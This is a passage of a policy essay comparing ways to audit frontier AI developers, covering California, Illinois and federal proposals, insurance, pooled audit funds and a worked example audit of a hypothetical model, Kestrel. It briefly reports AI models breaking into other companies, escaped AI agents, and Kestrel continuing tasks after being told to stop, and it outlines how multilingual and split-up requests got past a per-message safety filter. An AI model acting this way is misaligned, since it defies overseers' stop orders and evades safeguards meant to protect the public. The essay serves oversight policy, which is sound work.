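### Following the plan and having a good one

Even an honest auditor can address the wrong question. Auditors can check whether a company did what its safety framework promised (a compliance audit) or whether the framework, if followed, would keep the danger acceptably low (an adequacy audit).

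Tarn Labs promised to run its planning exercise on 80 people. A compliance auditor would look for 80 sets of results dated before the release, while an adequacy auditor would ask whether 80 people are enough. If the model raised the true success rate from 15 to 25 percent, a test with 40 people in each group would usually fail to distinguish that rise from chance. Osier AI promised only "proportionate" safeguards, so it would easily pass a compliance audit but struggle to pass an adequacy audit.

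Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. If the auditors check only whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, as they would have under the audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53, they will catch skipped tests but have to accept a weak framework. That would still be an improvement on SB 53, which requires no audit.

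California addressed the two questions in separate laws, both signed on September 9, 2026. AB 1405, which deals with compliance, allows only auditors on a state register to sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, starting January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. Auditors may not take or negotiate for a job with a client while they work on its audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that restriction, so an auditor can still work on an audit while hoping for a well-paid job with the client the month after it ends.

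Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organization must show expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing how to measure them, but it does not have to carry out compliance audits. Such a verifier could tell Tarn Labs that its plan was inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly. But the law does not require developers to hire a verifier, gives verifiers no right to see anything, and sets no penalty for a bad assessment. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm.

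An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. A later draft would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to a July 2026 analysis for the California Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a much-reduced bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, treats the bill as having failed, which is true of the lawsuit protection but not of the bill itself.

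### Five choices in each design

The table compares the main American designs. Its Illinois entries assume an ordinary compliance audit, in which the company hires the auditor and opens its records.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | Newsom's recommendations | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Signed; state must set criteria for verifiers by January 2028 | Introduced in Congress in July; not passed | Advice to legislators; not binding | Voluntary pledges |
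| Who sets the standard? | Mostly the developer, in its framework | The state for verifiers; nobody for models | Congress sets duties; developers manage the risks | The state | The developer |
| Who picks the checker? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from a licensed list | Possibly the state | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, at market rates | The developer | The developer, plus a surcharge | Undecided |
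| What may the checker see? | Records of compliance | Whatever the developer agrees to | What the audit requires | "Sufficient" access to models | Undecided |
| What follows a bad finding? | Evidence the state could use | Nothing automatic | A report to federal overseers, who could suspend a model in an emergency | A report to the state, which could order a shutdown in an emergency | Whatever the developer decides |

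Connecticut has a smaller scheme. AI Frontiers reports that the state's spring 2026 AI law lets it approve up to five verifiers for a pilot program, and that their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest developers nationwide. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also lists incident reports and continuing assessments among the requirements. Verifiers would need a federal license, which is stricter than the self-certification in Anthropic's leaked draft. Trahan's revised November outline has not become law either, and any bill Congress leaves unfinished when its term ends on January 3, 2027, has to start again.

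Newsom's recommendations of November 18 go further than any enacted law. Licensed verifiers would test models against the state's baseline standards throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would send regulators their unredacted findings. Given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, officials could order an immediate halt, which the developer could then challenge in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive order that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports.

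California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). In a statement to CalMatters, he named incident reporting and shutdown powers. Assigning auditors has less support, and under Newsom's recommendations, the state would only consider it.

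The companies themselves propose letting evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged this in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed to do the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to. In October, OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts.

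An embedded evaluator can learn things that a visiting auditor would not. Someone who read Anthropic's test logs every week might have noticed that its models had broken into other companies, months before Anthropic did. But long contact also makes evaluators more deferential to the company. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps examiners inside large banks, and a review it commissioned in 2009 from David Beim, a finance professor, found that the examiners had grown too deferential to those banks.

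Another difficulty is that outside evaluators depend on what a developer's staff feel able to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and disputes Balesni's account. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

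These designs mostly repeat the part of Gujarat's system that didn't work. Gujarat already required annual audits before the experiment, so Illinois can't expect much from an audit requirement alone. SB 813 forbids verifiers to accept fees that depend on their findings, which prevents open bribes, but verifiers would still hope to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act would add licensing, but developers would still choose and pay their checkers. Newsom's recommendations could lead to neutral assignment of verifiers and would let the state revoke their licenses, though companies would still pay the fees. Embedded evaluators so far have none of the protections introduced in the Gujarat experiment. No design clearly provides for a second team to repeat some of the first team's tests, though this would probably be the cheapest of the Gujarat reforms to copy.

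### Auditors with an auditor of their own

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for better audits. It argues that publishing more information can't create well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Auditors would therefore have access to the company's internal information, including its models, training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and would interview its staff. The audit would cover the whole organization, including models that customers never use.

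Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material and takes less on trust. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They want the first level for frontier AI in general and the second soon for the leading developers, but concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

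This scale would make the limits of each audit clearer. If Tarn Labs passed at the first level, the public would know that the auditor hadn't checked whether the company was hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a report on a model can be out of date within days.

To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose that government create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up in 2002 after Enron's auditors had approved misleading accounts.

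The PCAOB's record offers qualified support, because its inspections have exposed weak audits better than they have prevented them. In its 2023 inspections, about 46 percent of the audits reviewed lacked enough evidence for the accountants' opinion. The board deliberately examines riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, inspectors keep finding poor work more than 20 years after the reform, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

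The usual objection to auditing plans is that too few people can do the work. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A rough calculation suggests that the number of auditors needed is manageable. If a dozen developers each released four major models a year, and each model occupied ten specialists for six weeks, auditing them would take about 63 people working full time. The same companies employ thousands of people. The main problem may be that developers can outbid auditors for any specialist they want to hire.

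Even well-paid auditors need rules to judge each other by. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because the field lacks objective standards of audit quality, Citizen Portal reported. The point is fair, but auditors are unlikely to develop standards without audits to do. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), California's agency expected a 2025 draft of the register to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, which is little compared with what the companies spend.

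Developers have a stronger complaint about trade secrets. An evaluator who works at Tarn Labs in March and at Osier AI in June will still remember what she saw at Tarn. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive files on site, to only part of the audit team, under strict confidentiality terms. This arrangement protects the company, but if the terms also cover the findings, the public learns nothing from the audit. A regulator would need to receive the full report, as Newsom's recommendations propose, and decide what to publish.

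### Insurers with money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes replacing hired auditors with insurers. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would assess them before setting a price. Unlike an auditor, who keeps the fee even after misjudging the danger, an insurer would pay for that mistake out of its own capital.

Suppose Tarn Labs needs $10 billion of cover, and an accident would use all of it. An insurer that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 a year has to charge at least $10 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the insurer will pay out an average of $100 million a year while collecting $10 million, so it has reason to send demanding inspectors. Tarn Labs also has a reason to fund safety work. If a $40 million program cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the insurer was convinced that it had, the premium would fall by $90 million a year.

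The weakness of relying on insurers is that they may misjudge how much a safety measure reduces risk. Car insurers know what a new brake is worth because they have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has such records for engineered pandemics. An overoptimistic insurer could also win customers for years with low prices before a claim exposed the mistake, which would reward leniency much as competition among auditors does. Insurers seem aware of the danger to themselves, since Brundage and colleagues mention that some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

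The insurer's liability would also be limited, to $10 billion, so the insurer would have no financial reason to care about safeguards that kept a $10 billion disaster from becoming a $300 billion one.

The American nuclear industry has a partial solution to this problem. Each site must buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial interest in each other's safety. A similar pool could suit an industry with a dozen developers, though it would still cover only a fraction of the losses in the worst cases. Compulsory insurance is better suited to costly but survivable accidents, such as a break-in by escaped AI agents, and covering these could begin to give insurers the loss records they now lack.

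### A pooled fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal most like Gujarat's reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect a fee from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Tarn Labs couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work or punish a strict one by hiring somebody else.

Such a fund can also address the complaint that audits favor large companies. If an audit costs $5 million, Tarn Labs pays 0.17 percent of its $3 billion revenue and Osier AI pays almost 1 percent of its $520 million. If both paid the same share of revenue into a fund for the two audits, Tarn Labs would contribute about $8.5 million and Osier AI about $1.5 million. Tarn Labs might object to subsidizing a competitor's audit, but the alternative is a fixed charge that takes nearly six times as large a share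 of the smaller company's revenue.

The one serious flaw in the Federation's plan is that companies would choose whether to join. A developer with something to hide could stay out, and one that disliked its auditor could leave. The fee would have to be compulsory to have the effect it had in Gujarat, where plants couldn't opt out of the audit. Random assignment would also be less effective with so few evaluators. If only three organizations can test for loss of control, Tarn Labs will meet each of them often enough to build a relationship.

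Newsom's advisers would add a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Giving outside researchers more computing power could eventually produce more auditors. But a surcharge raises the price of a thorough audit more than that of a quick one. A charge on companies' revenue or computing power would raise the same money without discouraging thorough audits.

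### An industry body under government supervision

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by their fees. It writes rules, examines firms, fines them and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body like this could pay salaries closer to the industry's and rewrite a test in weeks. It would also have a power that the chemical industry's voluntary program lacked in practice, since a developer it expelled would have to stop releasing models.

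FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can dominate it. A body for frontier AI might have a dozen members, with three or four supplying most of the money and expertise. Those few could write tests that suited their own methods, and Osier AI would then have to rebuild its procedures. SB 813 carries a mild form of this risk. The state's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, but they must also include safety experts, and the state agency makes the final decision.

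The supervising agency may miss the same problems as the industry body. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm without discovering his fraud, and Madoff had once been a senior figure in FINRA's predecessor. This is only one case, and no regulator catches everyone, but an AI industry body would need a majority of directors from outside the industry and a supervising agency with enough experts to question what it was told.

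### Testing by the government

A government laboratory doesn't need clients and can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private auditor should hold. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested leading models before release, though by agreement with the developers.

The American experience of 2026 was less encouraging. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who has worked in the White House and now works at OpenAI, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing program became a compulsory licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who ran it. He expected them to refuse every request for a general release until there was a standard. Officials had dismissed the new head of the federal testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within days of his appointment, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work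 order for much of the crisis.

Ball wrote that he wasn't speaking for OpenAI, but the company has an obvious interest in the question. His account is still a fair warning about what happens when a government takes the power to block models before it has the staff to judge them. Hatheway had made the opposite objection to the plan, arguing that its review wasn't oversight because it couldn't lead to any consequence, and wasn't independent because companies would help design it.

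A second experiment in Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2018, suggests that more inspections achieve little on their own. The state doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations but hardly penalized them more often, and pollution fell only slightly. A government that tests AI models would also need clear standards and the will to enforce them.

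Slow agencies could leave most of the testing to others if they kept the tasks only government can perform: setting the standard, assigning the auditor, receiving the full report and deciding whether to block a release.

### One model from first test to release

Suppose a law combines a duty to invest in safety with outside audits. Tarn Labs must give its safety staff enough people and computing power to test each model and fix the problems they find. Under a limit set by the state, no more than 1 percent of determined attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and get help with biological weapons may succeed. A pooled fund pays for the audits.

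Tarn Labs' staff make 1,000 attempts on a new model called Kestrel, and 8 (0.8 percent) succeed. The company sends the clearinghouse the result, the full logs, and a record of the staff and computing power it used. The clearinghouse excludes one auditor that did other paid work for Tarn Labs last year and picks another at random.

The auditor first checks compliance and finds that Tarn Labs ran every test in its framework. Then she reads the 1,000 attempts and sees that nearly all were single messages in English. She writes 1,000 of her own, many in other languages or spread over long conversations. This time 31 succeed, or 3.1 percent, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Tarn Labs followed its plan, but the plan was inadequate, and Kestrel fails.

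Tarn Labs' engineers find the cause within days because they built the system. A filter reads each message separately, so it misses a dangerous request split into harmless pieces. They spend four weeks and $3 million fixing it. The auditor then makes 3,000 new attempts, and 18 (0.6 percent) succeed. If the true rate were 1 percent, so few would succeed only about one time in 80. Her report gives both scores, so Tarn Labs can't hide the failure or keep retaking the test in private.

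The regulator receives the whole report and publishes a version without the successful attacks. Kestrel now meets the state's limit, so the regulator has no grounds to block it, and the company decides whether to release it. At the board meeting, the head of safety reports that Kestrel kept working after being told to stop in 2 of 400 long autonomous tasks. No state standard covers this yet. The board releases Kestrel as a chatbot and holds back the autonomous version. The law couldn't have forced that choice. The board could make it because the company had paid people to look for the problem, though nobody required it to.

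After the release, a second team repeats a sample of the auditor's attempts. If its results match hers, she earns a bonus from the fund. If they show she was careless or lenient, she can lose her accreditation. Tarn Labs' monitoring staff keep watching for new attacks, and a serious one would send Kestrel back for review.

The failed audit delayed Tarn Labs' product by four weeks. At $10 million a week, that cost the company $40 million in sales. Its managers have a good reason to spend another $1 million on harder tests of their own before the next model.
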